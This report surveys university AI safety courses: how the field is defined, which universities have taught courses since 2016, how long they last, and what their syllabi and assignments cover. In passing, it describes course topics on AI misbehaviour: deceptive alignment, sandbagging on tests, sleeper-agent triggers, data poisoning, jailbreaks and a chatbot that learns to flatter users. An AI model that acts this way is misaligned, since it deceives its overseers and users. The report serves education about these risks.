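# How AI safety courses spread through universities, and what becomes of the students

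## What counts as an AI safety course, and what it means for one to spread

An AI safety course is a university course about how AI systems can cause serious harm and how to prevent it. A few universities began offering these courses in the late 2010s, but most date from 2023 or later. The courses range from graduate seminars on recent research to classes that undergraduates teach to one another. Some instructors put their syllabi, lectures and assignments online, where students can learn from them without enrolling and other instructors can use them to build new courses.

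The research field behind these courses has grown quickly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 safety papers accepted at AI conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers.

AI safety means research and practice aimed at preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of control. An accident might be a medical chatbot recommending a fatal dose, and misuse might be a criminal using a model to write malware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as a scenario in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

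Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. A developer who trains a chatbot to win high ratings from users, for example, may unintentionally produce one that flatters them. Alignment is only part of safety because a system that does what a burglar intends is still dangerous. In the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors, alignment covers a system's behaviour, goals and values, though the contributors note that current work mostly concerns behaviour. Some researchers use the word even more loosely, according to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026). They call a system aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks people give it, which makes better alignment hard to distinguish from a better product. A course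 with "alignment" in its title could therefore spend most of its weeks on getting chatbots to follow instructions.

Researchers also disagree about where AI safety stops. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for the widest boundary, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Work on bias, misinformation and invasions of privacy would then count as AI safety just as much as work on runaway systems. They concede that people in the field often treat those topics as marginal and reserve "safety" for catastrophic risks from future systems. They argue that the boundary matters because it affects what researchers read, whom they work with and which of them policymakers listen to.

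The choice of definition also changes the number of courses. On the wide definition, almost every class on algorithmic bias is an AI safety course. The narrower definition emphasizes serious harm, which is closer to how the field's members sort their work, so it suits a study of who goes on to join them. But it misses some students who go on to prevent harm from AI, such as one who takes an ethics class and then goes on to audit hiring software for discrimination.

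### Ethics, trustworthy machine learning and literacy

AI ethics has its own literature and conferences. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes a field that formed around fairness, transparency, privacy, sustainability and accountability, with particular attention to the people AI systems affect. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the difference between safety and ethics to how researchers explain failures. Safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look to the institutions around the system and the old inequities it repeats on a larger scale.

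Roytburg and Miller also measured how separate the two groups are. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, labelled each by its safety and ethics keywords, and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. The split is probably less sharp than that figure suggests, because 51% of authors with two or more papers had work that matched keywords from both lists. Still, students who take an ethics course will mostly read different literature from those who take a safety course.

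Trustworthy machine learning is harder to separate from safety. It is the technical study of how to keep models reliable, private and secure under adverse conditions. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026), a paper on AI safety teaching in Japan and elsewhere, lists a Carnegie Mellon course of this type. The course's topics include two that safety researchers also work on: data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted examples in the training data, and jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

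AI literacy courses are meant for a much broader audience. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) describes a course for a whole university community, including students in non-technical subjects. It cites a definition of AI literacy as understanding AI, using it, evaluating it and knowing the ethical issues.

The four kinds of course would treat the medical chatbot differently. In a literacy course, students would learn to check its advice before acting on it. Ethics students would debate who is responsible for the patient's death and whether the system serves some patients worse than others. In a trustworthy machine learning course, students would measure how often the error recurs when the patient words the question differently. Students in a safety course might run the same measurement, then examine whether training had rewarded the model for sounding right, and how anyone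 would catch the fault in a system that outperformed its overseers at medicine.

Tan and colleagues ask less of safety education than that. They want students to recognise common failures, plan simple tests for them and propose remedies. They distinguish this from ethics, which deals with values, norms and effects on society. Their definition works well for a first course, but a class could meet it without ever mentioning loss of control.

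### Credit, sponsors and discussion groups

The subject settles only half of the question, because people also use "course" for arrangements that demand very different amounts of work.

A credit-bearing course appears in a university's catalogue and counts towards a degree. A student-led course also carries credit, but students design and teach it under a faculty sponsor. The best-known examples are the DeCals (short for "Democratic Education at Cal") at the University of California, Berkeley. Undergraduates propose and lead them, the Academic Senate approves them, and students earn one or two units on a pass/no-pass basis. According to UC Berkeley's *on campus opportunities* page, there are more than 300 DeCals a year across all subjects. Approval therefore shows that a class met the university's rules, but it is little evidence that any computer science professor took an interest in it.

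A reading-group programme is a series of discussion sessions without academic credit. Student groups and charities run most of these programmes, often with a fixed curriculum and a trained facilitator for each small group. They can cover the same material as a catalogue course, but they aren't graded, so students lack the usual reason to do the reading in a busy week.

### Three hard cases

Stanford keeps an online list of courses on "safe, robust, and trustworthy AI systems". Its classes on governing AI and validating safety-critical systems fit the definition reasonably well. But the list also includes Principles of Robot Autonomy, Advanced Feedback Control Design, and State Estimation and Filtering. State estimation is the mathematics of working out, for example, where a drone is from noisy sensor readings. Better estimates mean fewer crashes, so the subject does prevent harm. But engineers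 need the same mathematics to make the drone fly at all, and a student could master it without thinking about AI risk. The Singapore Consensus has a more limited scope, excluding narrow systems such as self-driving cars and concentrating on general-purpose AI. Stanford's list is best read as a mix of AI safety courses and useful preparation for them, so counting every entry as a safety course would overstate how much AI safety Stanford teaches.

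The second case, MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), is much more clearly about AI safety than a robotics class is, but it is a reading group. It has an mit.edu address, teaching assistants and a curriculum that includes sessions on deceptive models, on keeping control of systems that may be misaligned, and on careers in the field. It lasts eight weeks, and its organisers assign no work outside the weekly meeting. Its participants should therefore be counted separately from students who took a semester of graded work.

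Some ethics courses also touch on alignment. *Ethics for Engineers* (2020), available on MIT OpenCourseWare, MIT's free archive of teaching materials, is a seminar graded on weekly written answers (55%), participation (30%) and a final oral presentation (15%). The first question in its description is how to align our aims with those of autonomous AI systems, but none of the thirteen sessions in its published calendar is devoted to alignment. Students read about unemployment, autonomous weapons, privacy, biased algorithms and whether one can love a machine, alongside Plato and Aristotle. Tan and colleagues include MIT's ethics teaching in their table of AI safety education, under the label of ethics and governance, so careful people could disagree about whether this class counts as an AI safety course.

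A workable rule is to treat a course as an AI safety course only if preventing serious harm from AI is the organizing theme of its syllabus. An ethics course that spent one week of thirteen on alignment would not qualify, though a good count can still record that week as AI safety teaching.

### Why teaching might multiply a professor's influence

A professor who wants more people to work on AI safety can supervise them or teach them. Supervision is slow. If she has five doctoral students at a time and each stays five years, about one finishes every year. Tan and colleagues had 35 students in their seven-week course in 2024. On headcount alone, that equals about 35 years of her doctoral graduates.

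Comparing the number of students overstates the effect of the class, because each of those 35 students had only about 25 hours of teaching (seven sessions of three and a half hours), while an advisee (a student whose research a faculty member supervises personally) works on the subject for years. Comparing results is fairer. Suppose that every advisee becomes a safety researcher, and does so only because of the supervision. A class of 35 then matches a year of supervision if one student, just under 3% of the class, becomes a safety researcher only because of the class. The required share is even lower if some of the advisees would have entered the field under another supervisor.

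So the argument requires only a small effect per student, and it gets stronger when other universities can reuse the material. A professor can share her slides with a second instructor elsewhere, though not her weekly meetings, and that instructor can then teach another 35 people with almost no extra work from her. The argument is weaker for students who leave the class wanting to do research, because they may need supervisors, and teaching more students does not produce more supervisors, at least not for several years.

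### From a course to a career

For a course to add to the number of people working on AI safety, a university must first offer it, and people must take it in the classroom or study its open materials. Instructors elsewhere may also adopt it and teach it to their own students. Some of the people who study it must then change what they do, for example by picking a different thesis topic or applying for a research fellowship, and some of those must find work in AI safety. People drop out at every step, so a course that reaches many people may lead very few of them to work in the field.

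In a hypothetical example to help define the terms, 60 students enrol in a new AI safety course at one university. Of these, 48 finish it and 12 leave after the third week.

A course's reach is the number of people who receive some of its teaching, reported along with how much they receive. Here the reach is 60 people, of whom 48 received the whole course and 12 received three weeks of it.

A course is adopted when another instructor elsewhere teaches it, or a recognisable part of it. Suppose one of the 60 moves to another university and passes the syllabus to a lecturer there, who teaches half of it to her own class. Each of her students adds half as much to the course's reach as a student who took the whole course. Her students are not added to the 60, and their careers should be counted separately.

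Conversion is the share of a course's students who do AI safety work later, under a stated definition and by a stated date. Two years on, nine of the 60 students, or 15%, have a job or a doctoral project mainly about AI safety. Including the six others who help with unpaid projects raises conversion to 25%. If the instructor counts only the 30 students who answered a survey, including all nine, she could report 30%. All three calculations are correct for the same class. Real surveys can have gaps of this size. Tan and colleagues received replies from 19 of their 35 students, and they warn that satisfied students may be over-represented among those who replied.

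Selection means that people already drawn to AI safety are more likely to enrol. Suppose 20 of the 60 students had planned to work on AI safety before the first lecture, and seven of the nine converts came from that group. Much of the 15% conversion rate would then be due to who enrolled.

The counterfactual effect is the difference between what students did after a course and what the same students would have done without it. In an invented class one can simply stipulate the second half of that comparison:

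| Two years later | Already planned to work on AI safety | Had no such plan | Whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| In AI safety work, after the course | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| In AI safety work, had there been no course | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Counterfactual effect | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The course added three people, a third of what one might infer from the conversion figure. Three is a net number, so the lectures may have drawn in four students and persuaded one keen newcomer not to enter the field. With real students, nobody can observe the third row, so researchers have to estimate it, for instance from similar people who did not take the course.

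The table also shows how conversion rates can mislead an instructor choosing whom to admit. Two of the course's three additional people came from the students without a plan. But those students converted at 5%, while the students with a plan converted at 35%, so a selection committee that wanted impressive results would fill the course with students who had a plan.

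## Which universities teach AI safety, and since when

In autumn 2018, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell taught a graduate course at the University of California, Berkeley, called Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a single system that can act competently in a broad range of domains. Most of the early thinking about keeping such a system safe took place outside universities, so it was unusual for someone as established as Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, to teach the subject.

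Berkeley had offered such a course before the one by Critch and Russell. A progress report from the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2020) lists three of the centre's graduate courses. Russell and the roboticist Anca Dragan taught Human-Compatible AI in spring 2016. The Critch and Russell course followed two and a half years later, and in spring 2020 Russell taught Foundations for Beneficial AI with two philosophers and an economist. Russell uses "human-compatible" for roughly what other people call aligned, so 2016 is a defensible starting date. According to CHAI, Jaime Fernández Fisac became interested in the centre's work when he attended the 2016 course as a doctoral student. He later joined the Princeton faculty.

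Columbia University also taught AI safety before Critch and Russell did, if a course only partly about safety counts. Between January and May 2018, students in a Columbia course on AI and society spent four sessions on superintelligence, reading most of Nick Bostrom's book on AI systems far more capable than people, and two sessions on AI safety. They had a take-home exam and a final paper. Most of the other weeks covered regulation, jobs, predictive policing, autonomous weapons and machine morality. The economist Joseph Stiglitz was one of the guests.

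Two courses at Carnegie Mellon are borderline for a different reason, because they are about preventing harm but focus on autonomous machines rather than general-purpose systems. Carnegie Mellon University's *Trustworthy AI Autonomy* (2022), which ran in spring 2021 and spring 2022, dealt with adversarial attacks, safe reinforcement learning and the testing of autonomous machines. The university has also offered a graduate seminar called *Embodied Artificial Intelligence Safety*, about robots that must, for instance, never cross caution tape. Whether these courses belong on the same list as one on controlling AGI depends on how much weight one gives to general-purpose systems.

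### The courses that began in autumn 2023

At least three new courses started in autumn 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. At Princeton, Elad Hazan taught COS 597Q, a graduate-level seminar open to undergraduates who had already studied machine learning. In *AI Safety & Alignment*, Hazan asked what "existential and social risks" modern AI systems pose. He left out fairness because other Princeton courses covered it.

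Daniel Brown's course at the University of Utah, *Human-AI Alignment* (CS 6960), was closer to robotics. Brown spent most of the term on machines that learn from human demonstrations, preferences and corrections, and one session, shortly before Thanksgiving, on existential risk. The schedule omits the year, but it was probably 2023, since the course began on Monday 21 August and the readings include OpenAI's blog post on ChatGPT.

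The third course, described in *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* (2023), was in a philosophy department. It was open to the whole university and meant for students with no prior exposure to AI. The course was called "Philosophy and The Challenge of the Future", so a catalogue search for "AI" would have missed it.

Roger Grosse taught alignment at the University of Toronto a few months later, in winter 2024. To the best of his knowledge, it was the fifth time a major university had taught the subject as a regular course, and three of the previous four were less than six months old. But at least seven earlier offerings could arguably count: three at Berkeley, one at Columbia and the three from autumn 2023. He may have counted only Berkeley's 2018 course and the three from autumn 2023, which would make Toronto's the fifth.

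Stanford's CS120, which ran in autumn 2024, covered the technical problems of making AI systems reliable and aligned (Stanford University, 2024). It was easier for newcomers than the Princeton seminar. It pointed students who had never read an AI research paper to guides on how to do so, and for the final project students could write a literature review or policy recommendations instead of running experiments. Princeton offered a second seminar, COS 598A, in spring 2025, this time taught by Peter Henderson. Harvard followed that autumn with a graduate course, CS 2881R, which required a background in proofs, probability and machine learning (Harvard University, 2025).

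Oxford's course, *AI Safety and Alignment* (Barez, 2025), ran for five days, from 13 to 17 October 2025. Any student at the university could attend the lectures, but the afternoon labs were reserved for doctoral students in one programme, AIMS, who also had to write a 1,500-word report to pass. AIMS students had 24 hours of lectures and labs before the final day of guest speakers, about three-quarters of the class time in the semester-long course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass), which had 26 meetings of 75 minutes. Other Oxford students had half as many hours and no assessment, so attendance at the lectures is a poor measure of how many people took the full course.

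The UMass course, CS 690S, is worth three credits. Niekum taught it in spring 2026 (Niekum 2026, *AI Alignment*) and is teaching it again this autumn, to graduate students in computer science only.

| University and course | When | Instructor | Level and credit | Known offerings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, CS 294-125, Human-Compatible AI | Spring 2016 | Russell, Dragan | Graduate, credit | 1 |
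| Columbia, AI and society (borderline) | Spring 2018 | – | Graded, with exam and paper | 1 |
| Berkeley, CS 294-149, Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence | Autumn 2018 | Critch, Russell | Graduate, credit | 1 |
| Berkeley, CS 294-166, Foundations for Beneficial AI | Spring 2020 | Buchak, Holliday, Kariv, Russell | Graduate, credit | 1 |
| Carnegie Mellon, 24-784, Trustworthy AI Autonomy (borderline) | Spring 2021, spring 2022 | – | Credit | 2 |
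| Princeton, COS 597Q, AI Safety & Alignment | Autumn 2023 | Hazan | Graduate, open to undergraduates, credit | 1 |
| Utah, CS 6960, Human-AI Alignment | Autumn 2023 | Brown | Graduate, credit | 1 |
| Toronto, alignment | Winter 2024 | Grosse | Graduate, credit | 1 |
| Stanford, CS120 | Autumn 2024 | Lamparth | Mixed backgrounds, credit | 1 |
| Princeton, COS 598A, AI Safety & Alignment | Spring 2025 | Henderson | Advanced seminar, credit | 1 |
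| Harvard, CS 2881R | Autumn 2025 | Barak | Graduate, credit | 1 |
| Oxford, AI Safety and Alignment | October 2025 | Barez | Assessed for AIMS doctoral students; lectures open to other students | 1 |
| UMass Amherst, CS 690S, AI Alignment | Spring and autumn 2026 | Niekum | Graduate, 3 credits | 2 |

Excluding the two borderline courses, there were three offerings between spring 2016 and summer 2023, all at Berkeley. From autumn 2023 to autumn 2026 there were nine, at seven universities. The real increase may be smaller, because instructors take down old course pages or move to another university and leave dead links. But many early courses would have to be missing from the count to explain the whole increase, and Grosse also had the impression of a sudden start at the time.

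All the universities in the table except Oxford are in North America, and the table also favours universities whose instructors post their schedules openly in English. It therefore doesn't show how much universities in China, India or continental Europe teach. Tan and colleagues' work on Japan suggests that the subject has spread beyond English-speaking universities. Researchers have compared AI degrees across countries, but to answer other questions. He, Pang and Lam (2024), for example, found that AI courses made up 21% to 41% of the required courses in AI majors at eight leading Chinese and American universities, but a degree could be at the top of that range without any safety teaching.

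### What MIT and Cambridge teach for credit

At MIT, a student group called MIT AI Alignment runs the programme with "AI safety" in its name. The group ran this reading group in both spring and summer 2026, so it was at least as regular as any of the credit-bearing courses in the table. Reading groups can repeat this quickly because they need only a room, a curriculum and facilitators.

MIT has also given credit for courses in related subjects. In spring 2018, Ito and Zittrain (2018) taught *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* there, a cross-disciplinary course on algorithmic decisions, autonomous systems and the balance between regulation and innovation. Through this course and Ethics for Engineers, MIT was teaching students about the harms of AI well before the current wave. Neither is an AI safety course in the sense used here, but that does not mean MIT has none. It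 has at least one person who could teach one, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who gave his job talk on misalignment and who, CHAI reported in 2020, would join the faculty the following year. He was later a guest lecturer in Brown's course at Utah.

Cambridge is best known in this field for a reading programme, AGI Safety Fundamentals. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote the curriculum, and the local effective altruism group ran it. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many regard AI as one of the largest risks. BlueDot, a charity, later took over the programme, according to a participant's notes, *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (2023). Another group's *Technical AI Safety Reading List* adapts the Cambridge syllabus. Before universities offered many courses, newcomers often had little else to follow. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, which launched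 a rival curriculum for people with a technical background, credits Ngo's curriculum with filling "a huge hole".

The word "Cambridge" in a syllabus credit means that a student group, and later a charity, taught the material near the university. None of this shows whether a Cambridge department offers a safety course.

Years before CS120, Stanford Effective Altruism organised a seminar series on the safety of transformative AI. The series resembled a course but was not one. Its eleven meetings, several of them in the computer science building, included a "final exam" in the form of a group strategy exercise. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who later moved to OpenAI, spoke in the series while he was at DeepMind.

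### Why nobody has a reliable total

The closest attempt so far to count the universities that teach AI safety by searching catalogues covers AI teaching as a whole. For *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) built software to find undergraduate AI majors, minors, concentrations and certificates in American computing departments. They covered 569 institutions, which together produced 86% of US computer science graduates in 2023. By April 2026, 249 of them (44%) had at least one AI programme, and there were 361 programmes altogether. The number of AI majors had risen from 62 to 73 since the end of January.

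The survey has no category for AI safety. Muzny and colleagues sorted required courses under headings such as machine learning, robotics and computer vision, and the closest to safety is "Responsible/Ethical AI". Of the 66 majors whose requirements they could analyse, 37.9% required such a course, as did 24.1% of 87 minors. A safety course might be counted there or under "Miscellaneous AI", but so would other courses, such as one on biased hiring software. The survey also covered only undergraduate programmes and left detecting electives to future research. Most of the courses in the table above are graduate electives, so the survey would have missed them even with a safety category.

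Berkeley, Princeton, Stanford, Utah, Harvard and UMass have all offered at least one course that is clearly about AI safety or alignment. These six are about 1% of the 569 universities. The true share must be higher, since six is only the number found, but it would have to be many times higher before American computer science students could expect their university to offer such a course. Dividing the number of safety courses by the 361 AI programmes would be meaningless, because a programme is a set of requirements that may include a dozen courses.

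The mapping also shows how hard a proper count would be. When Muzny and colleagues searched for departmental websites, about a third of the links they first found were wrong, and people had to check them by hand. Safety courses are harder to find than departments because many use a special-topics number, which a department reuses for whatever its staff want to teach that term. *Teaching*, Hazan's list of his own courses, has a seminar on control theory under COS 597D and another on AI safety under COS 597Q, so "COS 597" alone in an old timetable would give little indication of a course's subject.

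Course numbers can be misleading in other ways too. Northeastern University's *Trustworthy Generative AI* is one class with both an undergraduate number, CS 4973, and a graduate number, CS 6983, so a program that counts course numbers would count it twice. Princeton has used two numbers for the title AI Safety & Alignment, which could reasonably be counted as one course or two.

People may also disagree about whether a course teaches AI safety because they have read different descriptions of it. In spring 2026 Niekum's course description mentioned scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The catalogue entry for Niekum's autumn course leaves both out and instead mentions self-driving cars and good practice in studies of human subjects. The lectures may be much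 the same, but someone who read only the autumn entry could conclude that UMass was teaching a broader course on learning from human feedback rather than AI safety.

Asking experts doesn't solve the problem either. While planning the Harvard course, Barak (2025) used *Call for suggestions* to ask readers of an online forum for ideas and links to other courses. They named the courses of Hazan, Henderson and Grosse, and the one Lamparth taught with colleagues at Stanford. Another person replied that they had been teaching AI safety in a philosophy department for a couple of years. No one in the thread mentioned Utah or any of Berkeley's three courses. The thread wasn't a survey, and Barak also received replies elsewhere, but the people who replied follow the field closely and together named only about five courses.

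### Whether the courses last

A permanent course has its own place in the catalogue, and the department usually expects to find another teacher if the current one leaves, whereas a one-off seminar exists because a particular person wanted to teach it that term. Muzny and colleagues note that a new AI degree can take one or two years to get through a university's approval process, and that a concentration within an existing degree may face fewer barriers. A single seminar under a reusable course number is easier still and far quicker to start than a permanent course, which probably explains how several instructors could respond to ChatGPT within a year. Such a seminar can also lapse without anyone deciding to cancel it.

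Berkeley's three courses each had a different title, number and set of instructors, and only Russell taught all three. Students could study the subject about every two years, but the courses continued because of his commitment. Critch, who taught with him in 2018, became the full-time head of a start-up in 2022 and cut his work at the centre to about a day a week.

Princeton is the clearest case of a course that outlasted its first instructor. Hazan taught *AI Safety & Alignment* in autumn 2023, and Henderson (2025) taught it in spring 2025, after a gap of three terms, counting the summer. Henderson kept the title and most of the course description, including, almost word for word, the questions about what people are doing to make AI systems safe and whether current safeguards are enough. He changed "existential and social risks" in the opening question to "safety risks", dropped the mind-body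 problem from the description, and gave more of it to accountability and governance. He also replaced most of the student presentations with debates, in which some students defended a paper and others attacked it.

Elsewhere, either the same person has taught every known offering, as Niekum has at UMass, or only one offering is on record. It is too early to conclude much from this, because a course that began in autumn 2025 has had only one chance to be repeated, and many graduate seminars on well-established subjects run only every second year.

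Some arrangements look fragile, however. Lamparth gave 13 of the 19 sessions scheduled for Stanford's CS120, so his departure would have left a successor with most of the course to rebuild. Two of his guest lecturers, Sydney Katz and Anka Reuel, now appear as instructors on the university's list of safety courses, which suggests that Stanford has other people to draw on. The teachers of student-led courses, such as Berkeley's DeCals, leave within a few years, so each course depends on finding younger students who want to take it over.

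Curriculum guidelines also give a department little reason to replace its only safety instructor if that person leaves. Muzny and colleagues report that the most recent guidelines from the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, recommend 12 hours of AI in the 270-hour core of a computer science degree, up from none in 2013. The guidelines divide AI into twelve units, including search, planning, robotics, and applications and societal impact. Safety is not one of them, so a department could drop its safety course and still follow the guidelines in full.

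## What the syllabi have in common and where they differ

The same six topics appear in most of the public AI safety syllabi, although there is no agreed curriculum and instructors decide what to teach.

Learning from human feedback means training a system on people's judgements or demonstrations, rather than on a goal a programmer has written. Robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving safely when its inputs are unusual or someone is trying to make it misbehave. Interpretability means looking inside models, and scalable oversight means supervising work that people can't easily check. Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Governance covers the laws, institutions and company policies that constrain the people who build and use AI.

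Four courses have public schedules detailed enough to show how much time each topic gets: Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025), UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* (2026), the second year of Stanford University's CS120 (2025), and Barez's five-day Oxford course. The counts below are based on session titles and exclude introductions, recaps, project sessions and Oxford's day of guest speakers. Each of Oxford's three-hour lectures had three listed subjects, so each subject counts as one hour.

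| Topic | Princeton (10 weeks) | UMass (23 sessions) | Stanford (16 lectures) | Oxford (12 lecture hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 1 (10%) | 13 (57%) | 3 (19%) | 2 (17%) |
| Robustness | 1 (10%) | 3 (13%) | 2 (13%) | 0 |
| Interpretability | 1 (10%) | 1 (4%) | 1 (6%) | 1 (8%) |
| Scalable oversight | 1 (10%) | 1 (4%) | 1 (6%) | ½ (4%) |
| Evaluation | 1 (10%) | 0 | 2½ (16%) | ½ (4%) |
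| Governance and economics | 2 (20%) | 0 | ½ (3%) | 2 (17%) |
| Other | 3 (30%) | 5 (22%) | 6 (38%) | 6 (50%) |

Titles are a rough guide to content. For example, UMass has a session on red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It appears here under robustness but could just as well appear under evaluation. The biggest difference is the amount of time UMass spends on human feedback, and no plausible re-sorting would change that.

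Toronto's 2024 course doesn't fit in the table because Grosse announced its content by half rather than by week. He planned to spend roughly the first half on idealized models of powerful AI and the second on practical techniques for language models. The second half included human feedback, interpretability, robustness and scalable oversight, so the course had at least four of the six topics.

All five courses therefore cover interpretability and scalable oversight, but the amount of teaching on a topic can vary widely. UMass students had one 75-minute session on interpretability. Princeton students had a full class of two hours and 50 minutes. Oxford's AIMS doctoral students had about an hour of lectures, then a three-hour lab investigating the internals of a language model.

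### Human preferences or highly capable systems

Niekum's course at UMass is mainly about how a machine can learn what people want. He starts with behaviour cloning, in which a system copies what a person does, and then moves to inverse reinforcement learning, in which it infers the goal behind the person's actions. A robot that watches someone carry a full cup slowly, for instance, might infer that spilling is bad. Niekum spends three sessions on versions of this method. Only two of his 23 sessions, on AI risks and on deception, are mainly about how AI systems might become dangerous.

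Barez introduced his Oxford students to dangerous model behaviour on the first morning. They learned about deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals during training but does not, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Two days later they studied sleeper agents, models that behave well until a particular trigger appears.

Grosse moved further from existing systems, to idealized models such as optimal planners and universal induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction that no computer could fully carry out. He argued that researchers can often prove how such a system would behave, then change the assumptions and see whether the conclusion still holds. Another Stanford course, *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*, takes a similar approach. Its students discuss why a superintelligence might become misaligned and whether that could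 be catastrophic, with an emphasis on stating the ideas formally.

The disagreement is partly about whether lessons from today's models will apply to much more capable ones. If they will, preference learning is good preparation, because students can build the methods themselves and watch them fail. But some failures may appear only when a system is more capable than the people overseeing it, and a student who has spent most of a term on demonstrations and preferences would have had little practice thinking about them. Courses on idealized systems may teach valid proofs that don't apply to real ones. Grosse acknowledged that real systems will differ from his models in crucial ways.

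The two approaches are probably becoming more similar. Barez spent a lecture and a lab on training with human feedback, and Niekum's session on deception was not on his course's 2024 schedule.

### Technical work or policy

The UMass schedule has no session on governance. Stanford's CS120 spent half a lecture on it, and Princeton spent two weeks, one on liability, regulation and concentration of power and one on economics. Henderson's suggested readings for those weeks included a primer on American tort law and the papers of an antitrust case, which few computer science students would otherwise read. Oxford's fourth day covered governance, economics and security, and its afternoon lab was a policy exercise.

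A thin policy component matters less where students can also take a separate policy course. Stanford's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) met on Mondays and Wednesdays in the same term that CS120 met on Tuesdays and Thursdays, so a student could have taken both. It had no prerequisites, and its four instructors came from law, political science and computer science. For the first lecture, students read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, and *AI as Normal Technology*, which describes much more gradual change.

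Students outside the law school had three assignments, each worth 30% of the grade: a philosophy paper of 3,000 to 3,500 words, a group policy memo and a "technical governance lab". For the lab, students chose a capability such as deception or persuasion, criticised the existing tests for it and designed a better one. They could earn extra credit by trying their test on real models. Evaluation is thus a topic the two kinds of course share, since regulators and engineers both need to know whether a test measures what it is supposed to.

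### Breadth, depth and what students hand in

Stanford's CS120 is the broadest of the four courses in the table. Besides the six recurring topics, its 2025 lectures covered training data, mental health, formal methods and whether an AI system could want anything. Niekum's course at UMass went deeper into methods of learning from people, and his students could see how each method was meant to fix problems with an earlier one. Students who don't yet know which problem interests them may be better off with Stanford's variety, while those who already want to work on reward learning would get more from UMass.

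The assignments differ as much as the topics. At Princeton, a team project that began with a short grant proposal counted for half the grade, and debates about research papers counted for 35%. The audience scored each paper before and after its debate. Henderson's students therefore practised judging research much more than solving problems with known answers.

UMass students did more exercises. Programming homework, reading critiques and quizzes each made up 20% of the grade, and the final project made up 40%. Niekum wanted the project to contain about half as much material as a conference paper. The University of Toronto's 2024 course had two written homeworks, a paper presentation and a project, while Stanford's had weekly quizzes and a project worth a third of the grade.

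The kind of assignment a course sets depends partly on its subject. Preference learning has standard algorithms, so an instructor can ask students to program one and check whether it works. Brown did this in *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* at the University of Utah, where the three homeworks were on behaviour cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and learning from human feedback. An instructor can't check an answer about whether a safeguard would hold in a system that doesn't exist yet, so a paper, a debate or a project is a more natural assignment for that question.

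### A survey of curricula and a course in Tokyo

Tan and colleagues compared a similar set of courses and found that the university courses had three parts in common. Students first learn how AI systems work, then study safety concepts such as robustness and alignment, and also do evaluation work such as designing tests. The five syllabi fit this pattern fairly well if evaluation work includes homework and projects. UMass, for example, has no session called evaluation, but its students must test the algorithms they program.

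The survey also found less technical practice in Japan. Its table rates six entries from elsewhere and three from Japan on whether students do structured technical work, such as testing a model against attacks. Three of the six got a clear "Yes", while none of the Japanese entries rated higher than "Limited / varies".

That is weak evidence of a national difference, partly because the entries cover different subjects. The Japanese ones are a short course on AI and social justice, a set of electives on human-centred AI, and workshops on ethics and governance. MIT's ethics teaching, the closest match among the other six, was also rated "Limited". The survey is also inconsistent about Princeton, whose course is rated "Limited" in the table even though the text mentions coding projects that replicate or extend safety papers. Tan and colleagues call their selection illustrative rather than exhaustive,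 so their results describe nine programmes better than they rank countries.

They designed their own course, at Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo, to fill the gap they saw. It was meant for graduate students in science and engineering but also admitted exchange students, including undergraduates. Many students had used generative AI a lot but lacked the vocabulary to discuss its safety, and a minority knew very little machine learning. The first two weeks covered the basics of machine learning and generative models. Alignment began in the third week, and in the last week seven groups each presented a plan for assessing and reducing a particular risk. Students wrote no code, but each group had to explain who might be harmed, how to test for the problem, what would count as success and which remedy made sense.

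Of the 35 students enrolled, 19 answered the final survey. For each of three learning goals (machine learning fundamentals, applications, and ethics and safety), the percentages work out to 16 students who said they had at least "somewhat achieved" it and two who answered "not at all achieved."

The share of the whole class that achieved the goals would be 46% if none of the other 16 students had achieved them and 91% if all of them had. Tan and colleagues also didn't test students before and after the course, so the answers measure how much students felt they had learned. Some respondents wanted more coding, and the instructors considered adding five-to-eight-minute demonstrations that would show a failure without turning the class into a programming course.

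One group's project became a workshop paper at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. Workshops usually have a lower bar than the main conference, but passing peer review is still better evidence of skill than a student's own rating. However, this was one project out of seven, and Tan and colleagues call it anecdotal.

### Counting the readings that two courses share

Reading lists offer a more precise comparison than topic names. To measure overlap, count the readings that appear on both lists and divide by the number that appear on either:

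overlap = shared readings ÷ (readings on list A + readings on list B − shared readings)

The subtraction stops the shared readings from counting twice. Identical lists score 100%, and lists with nothing in common score zero.

Brown's schedule at Utah has 49 readings, including textbook extracts and a blog post. Henderson's at Princeton has 123, after removing repeats. Five are on both lists, which is 3% of the 167 different readings the two courses assign.

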